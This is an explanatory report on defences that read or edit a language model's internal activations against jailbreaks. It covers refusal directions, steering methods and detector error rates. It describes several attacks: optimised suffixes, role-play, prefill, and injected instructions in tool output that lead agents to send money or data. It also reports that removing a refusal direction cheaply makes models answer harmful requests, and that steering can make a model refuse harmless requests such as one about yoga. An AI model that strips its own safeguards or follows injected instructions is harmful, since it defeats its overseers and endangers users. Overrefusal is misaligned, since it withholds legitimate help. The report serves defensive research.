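# Defences that read or edit a language model's internal activations: how they work, what they cost and whether they transfer to new attacks

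## What does a white-box defence look at?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon, but users have found many ways around the refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Many defences against jailbreaks screen the text that the user types or the model produces. Others work on the numbers that the model computes between taking in a prompt and producing an answer. Some of these change the numbers to push the model away from a harmful answer, while others only read them and raise an alarm when they look abnormal.

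Researchers call defences that read activations and defences that edit them white-box defences. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a white-box defender as one with access to the model's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. A black-box defender has only the inputs and outputs. The internals include the weights, which are set during training; the activations, which the model computes afresh for every prompt; and the gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a weight or an input changed slightly.

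*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) of the filters and monitors that operators put around language models, criticised the field because evaluations often ignored the overhead of running a defence and many defences did not transfer to other models or other kinds of attack. Whether white-box defences deserve the same criticism depends largely on what information they can use.

### Tokens, layers and activations

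A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a token covers an average of 3.94 characters of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, which are blocks of computation that run one after another. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called the token's activation or hidden state, which the user doesn't see. Across all 32 layers, that makes 131,072 numbers for a single token and about 13 million for a prompt of 100 tokens.

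The lists at successive layers resemble one another more than this count suggests, because a layer does not replace the activation that it receives. It computes a change and adds it. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), put into words, the rule is:

activation after layer *n* = activation after layer *n* − 1 + change computed by layer *n*

The final activation is therefore the sum of the token's embedding (the list the model looks up for that token before the first layer) and the layers' 32 changes. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it rather than overwrite it, information from an early layer can persist through many later ones. This also lets an operator edit the stream by adding their own list of 4,096 numbers, which later layers process exactly as they would another layer's contribution.

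Each token has its own residual stream, and information passes only from earlier tokens' streams to later ones. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the two kinds of component in each layer. Attention uses the streams of the current token and all earlier ones, and the multi-layer perceptron, a small network that follows it, uses only the current token's stream. So only the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. The designer of a white-box defence has to choose which tokens and layers to use, and two defences for the same model may work on quite different activations.

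Each of the 4,096 numbers means little to a person on its own, so researchers mostly look for directions in the space that the numbers span. They sometimes use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most.

### What the words can hide

The argument for a white-box defence is that attackers can disguise harmful text. In one example from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's paper on its protection against jailbreaks, attackers persuaded a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A filter that read only the reply would have found text about flavourings, but the model had to keep track of which chemical each flavouring stood for, or its answer would have been useless to the attacker. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 papers on attacks and defences, argue that attacks that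 encode a request or split it into innocent-looking parts work only if the target model reconstructs the concealed task. A white-box defence looks for traces of the reconstructed task in the model's activations.

Anthropic, which uses such a defence, goes further and argues that an attacker can trick the model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. This holds only to the extent that those representations reveal what the disguise hides. Text filters can also get better at catching disguised requests. When Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with one classifier that saw the request and the reply together, successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half.

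White-box defences have the disadvantage of needing access to the model's internal activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text, so it can add a text filter but cannot inspect hidden states. Wang and colleagues list the need for white-box access as the main limit on defences that use internal features.

### Editing, detection and the other defences

Hong and colleagues sort defences by their goal, detection or mitigation, and then by the place where they act:

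| Goal | Place | What the defence does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Input | Classifies the prompt or infers its intent |
| Detection | Output | Classifies the reply or checks its probabilities |
| Detection | Inner state | Examines hidden states or gradients |
| Mitigation | Input processing | Rewrites the prompt or adds safety instructions |
| Mitigation | Model training | Trains the model on safety data or on attacks |
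| Mitigation | Model-side intervention | Edits weights or activations, or has the model revise its answer |
| Mitigation | Output processing | Filters, resamples or self-checks the reply |

The detectors covered in this report belong under "inner state", and activation editing, also called steering, belongs under "model-side intervention". Both act while the model is handling a request. Safety training also needs the weights, but it is finished before the model is deployed.

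Detectors and editing defences also fail in different ways. A detector scores activations without changing the answer, and the operator decides what follows an alarm, such as a refusal, a second check or a note in a log. The detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms. An editing defence that acts on every request raises no alarms, but it may damage the answers to harmless questions without leaving any record in the log. Designers can combine the methods by editing only when a detector fires. Researchers also draw the line between the two types differently. Wang and colleagues place circuit breaking, which stops a model from continuing once its internal state has turned harmful, among the methods that analyse internal states, while Hong and colleagues class it as a direct modification of the model.

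Access to internals does not guarantee a strong defence. Hong and colleagues tested nine defences against 20 attacks on 11 models, as far as access to each model allowed. The only inner-state detector they tested, GradSafe, compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts. It lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points. None of the nine defences used or edited hidden activations, so the comparison did not test the defences discussed here.

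### The attacks

The simplest attack is a harmful request with no disguise. It serves as a baseline, since some models comply with some of these requests anyway.

An optimised suffix is a string of characters that a search program appends to a request and alters step by step until the model complies. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose the alterations. The result often reads as gibberish, and a filter can sometimes catch it just because the text is so improbable. Role-play attacks are readable, and they set the request in a story or give the model a character with no rules. Template attacks produce many variants of complete prewritten prompts. Multi-turn escalation starts with an innocent question and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps, so a filter that judges each message separately may not flag any of them.

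In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. This requires an interface that accepts prefilled text, which is one reason some evaluations leave the attack out. Xu and colleagues exclude it because they want to measure weaknesses that arise from the model's own behaviour.

In indirect prompt injection, unlike all the attacks above, the user is honest and the attacker is someone else. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies it in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. The attacker plants an instruction in material that a tool returns, such as an e-mail, and the agent follows it and sends data or money to the attacker. The wording need not be dangerous, since sending money is an ordinary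 task for an agent with a payment tool. The instruction is an attack because of where it came from, so a detector that has learned to recognise dangerous subjects may miss it.

### Counting errors

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer. A jailbreak has to get past both the defence and the model's own tendency to refuse, so Wang and colleagues report separately how many attacks the defence let through. The rate also depends on which answers are counted as harmful, which another model usually decides. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a property of the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge together. In some cases they found that a low rate did not reflect safety, because the attack had disguised the request so heavily that the target model could no longer carry out the task.

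The operator of a detector sets a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so one means little without the other. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in a single figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

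None of these measures depends on how common attacks are, and in ordinary use they are rare. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and that its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, follows from a short formula:

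precision = (attack share × recall) ÷ (attack share × recall + harmless share × false positive rate)

Here it comes to 0.9%. With recall held at 90%, a lower false positive rate changes the picture as follows:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |

Increasing recall could not have the same effect. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, 99 out of 100 alarms would still be false at a false positive rate of 1%.

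*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described this problem in computer security. Its example is a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. Axelsson also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

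Detectors for language models also lose precision when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues tested one on records of agents' tool calls. It had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. That precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on the proportion of deliberately difficult harmless sessions in the test. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, far more than most operators are likely to meet. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a text detector for prompt injections had a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack and 0.070 when one in a thousand was.

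Some researchers now judge detectors mainly by their performance at very low false positive rates, such as the 0.1% used as an example in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). Products that look usable can fail badly by that standard. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight text classifier, caught 22.8% of injection attacks at its default threshold while wrongly blocking about 3% of harmless inputs. In the example of a million requests, it would catch 23 attacks and block some 30,000 harmless requests.

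The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm prompts a phone call to confirm a large transfer than when it blocks routine calls, and that attacks are a larger share of the cases checked if checks are limited to such high-value moments. Anthropic uses a cascade, in which a detector that needs little computation screens every exchange and sends only doubtful ones to a detector that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation, but the user never notices it. The company reports wrongly refusing 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic, compared with 0.38% for its earlier text-only system. If attacks were as rare as in the example above, even the lower rate would mean refusing about 500 harmless requests for every 90 attacks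 stopped.

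## How is a direction for harm found in a model's activations?

A direction is a list with as many numbers as an activation, scaled so that its length as a vector is 1. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a score called the projection. A detector can compare that score with a threshold, and an editing defence can raise or lower it by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation. Both need a direction along which harmful and harmless requests score differently.

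Researchers usually find a direction for harm by running the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and saving the activation at a chosen layer and token. They then compute the direction by principal component analysis, difference of means or a decomposition of paired differences. These methods can produce completely different directions from the same data. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and two harmless prompts gave (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) while two harmful prompts gave (1, 3) and (1, −3). Only the first number separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second varies more but is unrelated to harm, and might reflect the length of the prompt. Difference of means gives the first axis, but principal component analysis of all four activations gives the second because it has more variance.

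### Principal component analysis

PCA ignores the labels "harmful" and "harmless". It starts by centring the activations, which means subtracting their mean *m* from each activation *h*. It then forms the covariance matrix *C*, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together:

*C* = average over all prompts of (*h* − *m*)(*h* − *m*)ᵀ

Finally, it looks for the eigenvectors of *C*, the directions *u* that satisfy

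*C u* = *λ u*

where *λ* is the variance of the data along *u*. The eigenvector with the largest *λ* is the first principal component. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, use this component, computed from a pool of harmless and harmful prompts, as the "safety direction" of an editing defence.

In the example, the mean is (0, 0), the variance is 1 on the first axis and 9 on the second, and the two numbers do not vary together. PCA therefore picks the second axis, which has 90% of the variance. The harmless prompts score 3 and −3 on this axis, and so do the harmful ones, so a detector built on it would do no better than chance.

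PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, so it finds harm only if harm varies more than anything else. It would have found the first axis if the two classes had been further apart. Their means differ by 2, which contributes a variance of 1. They would have to differ by more than 6 to exceed the variance of 9 on the other axis. The researcher could also choose prompts of similar length, so that the second number hardly varies.

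The sign of a component is arbitrary too. If *u* satisfies the equation above, so does −*u*, and software may return either. Someone has to check which class scores higher, so the method still needs labels. An editing defence that added the component with the wrong sign would push the model towards compliance.

### Using the labels

Difference of means uses the labels from the start:

*d* = (mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) ÷ length of that difference

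In the example, the harmful mean is (1, 0) and the harmless mean is (−1, 0). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (2, 0), which scales to the unit vector (1, 0), the first axis. The sign is no longer arbitrary, since the vector points from harmless to harmful.

The second number cancelled out only because both classes had the same mix of values. If the harmful prompts were also longer, at (1, 3) and (1, 1), and the harmless ones shorter, at (−1, −1) and (−1, −3), the difference would be (2, 4), which points more along length than along harm. This can also happen with real prompts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed its directions from 300 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 300 in UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Any systematic difference in length or phrasing between the two collections would also affect the direction,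 and trained probes run the same risk.

One remedy is to match each harmful prompt with a harmless one that resembles it in everything else. The researcher subtracts the harmless activation from the harmful one in each pair, stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix *D*, and takes its top singular vector. This is the unit vector *v* that maximises

sum over all pairs of (difference · *v*)²

In the example, both matched pairs differ by (2, 0), so *v* points along the first axis. The researcher does not centre these differences, because subtracting their mean would leave only zeros.

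The top singular vector depends on how the prompts are paired. If each harmful prompt is paired with the wrong harmless one, the differences are (2, 6) and (2, −6), and the top singular vector is the second axis, again with 90% of the total. The average difference is still (2, 0), so difference of means doesn't depend on the pairing. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, a defence that both detects attacks and edits activations, pair prompts at random because real prompts that differ only in harm are hard to collect. With many prompts at each of the four points, random pairs would have an average squared difference of 4 on the first axis and 18 on the second. This ratio is better than PCA's 1 to 9, but the top singular vector would still be the wrong axis. Zhang and colleagues report that random pairs were good enough in their experiments, which suggests that harm stands out more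 in their data than in this example.

### A single direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result from difference of means. It covers 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Chat models wrap each message in a template, fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. At every layer and every template token after the instruction, the researchers averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens gives 160 candidate vectors. The researchers tested the candidates on further prompts and chose one per model, looking for a vector that stopped refusals when removed, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

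To remove a direction *r* from an activation *x*, they subtracted its projection at every layer and every token:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

In the four-point example, removing the first axis turns both (1, 3) and (−1, 3) into (0, 3), which erases the difference between harmful and harmless. Removing the second axis, the one PCA picked, would instead leave (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are as easy to tell apart as before.

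Removing the direction made the chat models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights, which cost under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed, though accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell consistently. On one benchmark, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers in 79% of cases, while the edited Llama 2 7B did so in only 23% with its default safety instructions and 80% without them.

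This result can help attackers as well as defenders, since an attacker who holds the weights can remove the same vector that a defence would add. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and said that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than for refusal.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that other directions also control refusal. They started from random vectors and used gradient descent to find ones with three effects. Removing the vector had to make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors that still had these effects when combined with any non-negative weights. All the combinations of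 such a set form a "concept cone". They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the one found by difference of means, the difference-of-means direction also weakened in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. They therefore call two directions "representationally independent" only if removing either one does not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test, although each new one was less effective than the last. In the smallest Gemma 2 model,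 removing four or more of them together bypassed refusal more often than removing the difference-of-means direction alone.

An optimiser can find a vector that forces a behaviour even if the model never normally uses that vector. To address this, the team searched for suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions through the prompt alone. These suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. This shows that a prompt can suppress that direction, but not whether ordinary jailbreaks do. The directions may also be less distinct than they seem, because the researchers trained all of them towards the same target answers, which they had produced by steering along the difference-of-means direction.

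Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, asked whether models use different directions when they refuse for different reasons. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories, which included hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. The directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts to at least 92%. Nearly all directions have similar effects at such a high strength, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to statements of confusion.

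Removing the direction for any one category made Gemma stop refusing at most 14% of the harmful prompts it had refused before, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories raised this to 81%. Joad and colleagues explain this with a shared core of refusal features and a tail of features specific to each category. They tested only three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the pattern holds more widely, a defence can make a model refuse by adding a single vector, but that vector alone will not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

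### Harmfulness without refusal

Data like that used by Arditi and colleagues cannot separate harm from refusal, because their models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones. Separating the two requires looking at the models' mistakes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. They then checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the template, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused.

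Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two averaged about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions did different things. The researchers therefore appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the normal answer for a harmless instruction from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than the low cosine similarity that the two directions have different effects.

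The angle between the two directions depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the directions are close together around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular around layer 27. They report the same pattern in five model families. An average over all layers, like the figure for Llama 2, can therefore hide layers where a defence could hardly tell the two apart. Chua and colleagues also found cases where signs of harm were absent from the activations for the prompt but appeared during the reply, so a defence that reads only the prompt may miss them.

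A model's activations contain information about harm even before the model learns to refuse. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts using what each layer's attention and multi-layer perceptron added to the residual stream. They also measured how far each addition shifted the model's preference from words that begin a compliant answer towards words that begin a refusal. The further training did not systematically make harmful prompts easier to distinguish. It did strengthen the perceptrons' shift towards refusal on harmful prompts in all 18 pairs, and the typical share of that shift that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. A model can therefore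 have information about harm but lack the later computation needed to refuse.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model that takes images as well as text. Every direction tested separated harmful inputs from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.80. The researchers then removed the directions to see whether refusal depended on them, and concluded that recognising harm does not control refusal.

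### What a PCA plot can show

Papers on white-box defences often plot each prompt as a dot, placed by its scores on the first two principal components and coloured by class. If the harmful and harmless dots form separate clouds, the two sets of prompts differ at that layer and token, and the difference is among the main sources of variation. The separation is some evidence of a real difference because principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the labels. With 256 prompts and 4,096 numbers for each, a method that uses the labels can nearly always find a direction that separates the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. PCA cannot create a gap in this way, although a researcher can still pick the layer whose plot looks best.

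The gap in the plot could reflect harm, the coming refusal, or a difference in style between the two collections of prompts. Several researchers had noticed that successful jailbreaks lie close to harmless prompts at the last token, and some took this to mean that the attack had made the model represent the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two may be close simply because the model accepts both. The same doubt applies to the plots in *Jailbreak Antidote*, where attack prompts sit between the harmful and harmless clusters in deeper layers.

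A plot can't show whether the model uses the difference in activations between two sets of prompts. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change, as Arditi and colleagues did. The plot also can't show where an attack that is in neither set would fall.

Overlapping clouds are also weak evidence that a layer holds no information about harm. In the four-point example, a plot of the first component alone would show the harmful and harmless prompts overlapping exactly, although the first axis separates them perfectly. In a real model, harm may lie on the tenth or fiftieth component, so it makes sense to try a method that uses the labels before giving up on the layer.

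## How do defences edit activations while the model answers?

An editing defence can remove a direction from a token's activation or shift the activation along that direction. In the four-point example from the previous section, harm lies along the first axis, so the direction *r* is (1, 0). Harmful prompts score 1 on it and harmless prompts score −1. Removal takes the harmful prompt at (1, 3) to (0, 3). A shift adds the same vector to every activation. Shifting by −2*r* takes (1, 3) to (−1, 3), the position of a harmless prompt.

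Both edits would help an attacker, because later layers would then process a harmful request as less harmful. A defence usually shifts activations the other way. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that its activation lies at (−1, 3). Adding 2*r* moves it to (1, 3), where the model refuses. But the edit also moves a harmless prompt at (−1, 3) to (1, 3), so applying it to every prompt causes needless refusals.

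A smaller shift can avoid the problem if disguised attacks lie between the two groups. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 0, harmless prompts lie at −1, and an attack lies at −0.5. A shift of 0.7 moves the attack to 0.2, so the model refuses it, but moves harmless prompts only to −0.3, so the model still answers them. The defence therefore depends on a gap between attacks and harmless prompts, and on a shift large enough to move attacks above 0 but small enough to keep harmless prompts below it.

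### Choosing the layer, the token and the strength

Zhang and colleagues choose the layer for JBShield by comparing harmful and harmless activations at every layer and taking the one where their average cosine similarity is lowest. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroArmor*, tried their edit at four layers of Llama 3 8B:

| Layer edited | Attacks not blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
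| Eighth from last | 17.20% | 5.10% |
| Fourth from last | 12.60% | 5.70% |
| Second from last | 10.30% | 6.00% |
| Last | 1.57% | 22.05% |

Moving the edit from the second-to-last layer to the last stopped most of the remaining attacks but nearly quadrupled the share of harmless prompts blocked. After the last layer, the model only has to turn the activation into next-token probabilities. No later layer can weaken an edit made there, so it affects the choice of words almost directly, which may explain both changes.

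Methods also differ in which tokens they edit. Shen and colleagues edit only the last token of the prompt, because harmful and harmless prompts differ most there along the safety direction the team uses. JBShield adds its vectors to the activations of every token in the prompt. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every token and every layer.

The right strength varies greatly between models. Shen and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B wrote coherent replies at strengths from −0.5 to 0.5, and Gemma 2 9B at strengths from −12 to 16. Zhang and colleagues avoid searching for a strength by setting it to the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, which would be 2 in the four-point example. Lin and colleagues normally set the shift to 22% of the activation's length. An activation at (−1, 3) has a length of about 3.2, so it would shift by about 0.7.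 Their system uses larger shifts for more suspicious prompts.

### Shifting every prompt

Jailbreak Antidote, the defence that Shen and colleagues built on the first principal component, shifts every prompt. It leaves most of the activation alone and changes only the 5% of coordinates where the component has its largest values, positive or negative. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, that is about 205 of them. The edit is

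*h*′ = *h* + *α* (*d* ∘ *m*)

where *h* and *h*′ are the activation before and after the edit, *α* is the strength, *d* is the component, *m* is a list with a 1 for each chosen coordinate and a 0 for every other, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Dropping most coordinates does little harm if a few of them carry most of the direction. If *d* were (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the two largest entries would hold 98% of its squared length, whereas any two entries of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would hold only half. Shen and colleagues found that real components had a few large entries and many small ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing 5% of the coordinates gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and usefulness as editing all of them. Editing 0.5% had too little effect, and editing the largest coordinates nearly always worked better than editing the same number picked at random. At equal *α*,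 editing every coordinate did far more damage to ordinary answers, but it is also a larger edit, so this comparison alone does not show that sparsity protects the answers.

The team tested nine models against ten kinds of attack, using 100 harmful requests. To measure usefulness, they had a judge model compare the defended model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the undefended model. A win rate of 50% means that the defence made no difference. The results for seven of the models were:

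| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6% | 0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 44.7% | 4.5% | 51.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 46.8% | 20.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4% |

The table leaves out Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 7B because their published success rates are identical for every defence, which suggests an error. The defence stopped nearly all attacks on Llama 3 8B but let through more than a fifth on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A text-based method that answers several reworded versions of the prompt and combines the results did better on Llama 3.1 8B, with 13.4% of attacks succeeding, but its win rate was only 26.6%.

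These success rates are probably too low. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the reply 10 out of 10 for harm, so a reply with most of the forbidden content could count as a successful defence. Most of the attack prompts were also ready-made. When three attack programs searched for new prompts against the defended models, 5% to 9% of attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B and 9% to 17% on Llama 2 7B. Those rates were still well below the undefended ones. For example, GCG succeeded 27% of the time against the undefended Llama 3 8B and 7% against the defended one.

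A negative strength *α* makes the model more compliant, as does a component with the wrong sign, but a user who can only send text cannot change *α*.

Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, change activations through training. Developers adjust the model's weights so that it diverts activations that would lead to a harmful answer, without any outside edits while it runs. Shen and colleagues found that attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B trained this way succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the original. Adding Jailbreak Antidote brought the rate below 1% for both. This suggests that an operator can combine the two methods, though the comparison comes from the designers of one of them.

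### Editing only suspicious prompts

Conditional steering puts a test, or gate, in front of the edit. The operator computes a score *s* from the activations and shifts only if the score exceeds a threshold *T*:

*h*′ = *h* + *α r* if *s* > *T*, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise

The gate has to detect an attack along a direction other than *r*, at another token or at another layer. If it only checked whether the activation it is about to edit looks harmful along *r*, a disguised attack at (−1, 3) would score the same as a harmless prompt, and the gate would never apply the edit where it is needed.

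AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no test with a matrix *M*, which computes a different shift for each activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *M h*

Its designers look for a matrix that turns harmless activations into a shift close to zero and harmful ones into a shift towards refusal. The vectors that a matrix turns into zero form its null space, so they want harmless activations to lie there. Suppose the harmless activations were (0, 3) and (0, −3) and the harmful ones (1, 3) and (1, −3). A matrix that turns (*x*, *y*) into the shift (2*x*, 0) would leave both harmless activations unchanged and move the harmful ones to (3, 3) and (3, −3).

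The original four-point example has no such matrix. Every point in the plane is a combination of the two harmless activations, (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), so a matrix that turned both into zero would turn everything into zero. Real activations, however, have thousands of numbers, and harmless ones may have only very small components in some directions. Uncentred PCA can find those directions, which have the smallest *λ*. The method works to the extent that the activations of harmful prompts, including disguised ones, have components in those directions.

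Activation capping also leaves many activations untouched. Work on the "assistant axis", published in January 2026, limits activations along a principal component that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. If *u* is that component and *τ* the limit, the rule is

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *τ* − *h* · *u*) *u*

With *u* = (1, 0) and *τ* = 0, an activation at (1, 3) does not change and one at (−1, 3) moves to (0, 3). An activation just past the limit moves only slightly, whereas a fixed shift would move it by the full amount. Capping seems best suited to role-play attacks, which try to draw the model out of its usual role. An attack that leaves the model in that role would not trigger capping, because the activations would stay within the limit.

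### Strengthening one concept and weakening another

JBShield uses two directions to decide when to edit activations and to make the edit. Zhang and colleagues compute a "toxic" direction from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and a "jailbreak" direction from the differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. They argue that a model still recognises the harm in a jailbreak, but that the jailbreak adds a second signal that makes the model comply.

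To interpret the directions, they checked which output words each one favours. In Mistral 7B, the toxic directions for plain harmful prompts and for GCG attacks both favoured "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction for attacks that another model had written and refined favoured "yes" and "sure", and the one for role-play attacks favoured "character" and "persona". Directions for other attacks favoured words with no obvious meaning, such as "bekan" and "plaat", so the interpretation fits some attacks much better than others.

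Suppose harmless prompts have an average activation of (−1, 0), harmful ones (1, 0) and jailbreaks (1, 4). The toxic direction is then (1, 0) and the jailbreak direction is (0, 1). For a new prompt at (1, 4), JBShield first subtracts the harmless average, which gives (2, 4), and finds a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the toxic direction. It then subtracts the harmful average from the original activation, which gives (0, 4), and finds a similarity of 1 with the jailbreak direction. If both similarities exceed their thresholds, JBShield treats the prompt as a jailbreak. It then adds 2 along the toxic direction and subtracts 4 along the jailbreak direction, which moves the activation from (1, 4) to (3, 0). In a real model, the two directions may come from different layers, and JBShield makes each edit at the layer its direction came from.

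A plain harmful request at (1, 0) has no jailbreak component, so it would not open the gate. JBShield leaves such requests to the model's refusal training.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks on five models and report that JBShield reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. On Mistral 7B, however, 10% of attacks still succeeded, with rates of 36% for GCG attacks and 24% for prompts collected from the internet. The team had calibrated the defence with 30 examples of each kind of attack, so the 2% covers only kinds of attack that the defence was prepared for. The average rose to 12% without the toxic half of the edit and to 13% without the jailbreak half.

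The team also ran three attack programs that searched for a successful prompt while trying to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. Their average success rates were 3.6%, 4.0% and 0.4%, and the highest rate on any one model was 18%. The paper's text gives the first average as 0.4%, but the figures in its results table average 3.6%. Other researchers reported in 2026 that JBShield's low rates did not hold against an attacker who knew the defence.

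### Comparing a prompt with safe versions of itself

JBShield compares every prompt with the same averages, whereas NeuroArmor builds a separate reference for each prompt by writing three safe variants of it. For a suspicious prompt, the variants might be requests for a risk analysis, an explanation of why a model would refuse, or a lawful alternative. NeuroArmor runs the model on the prompt and the variants and compares the activations at the last token.

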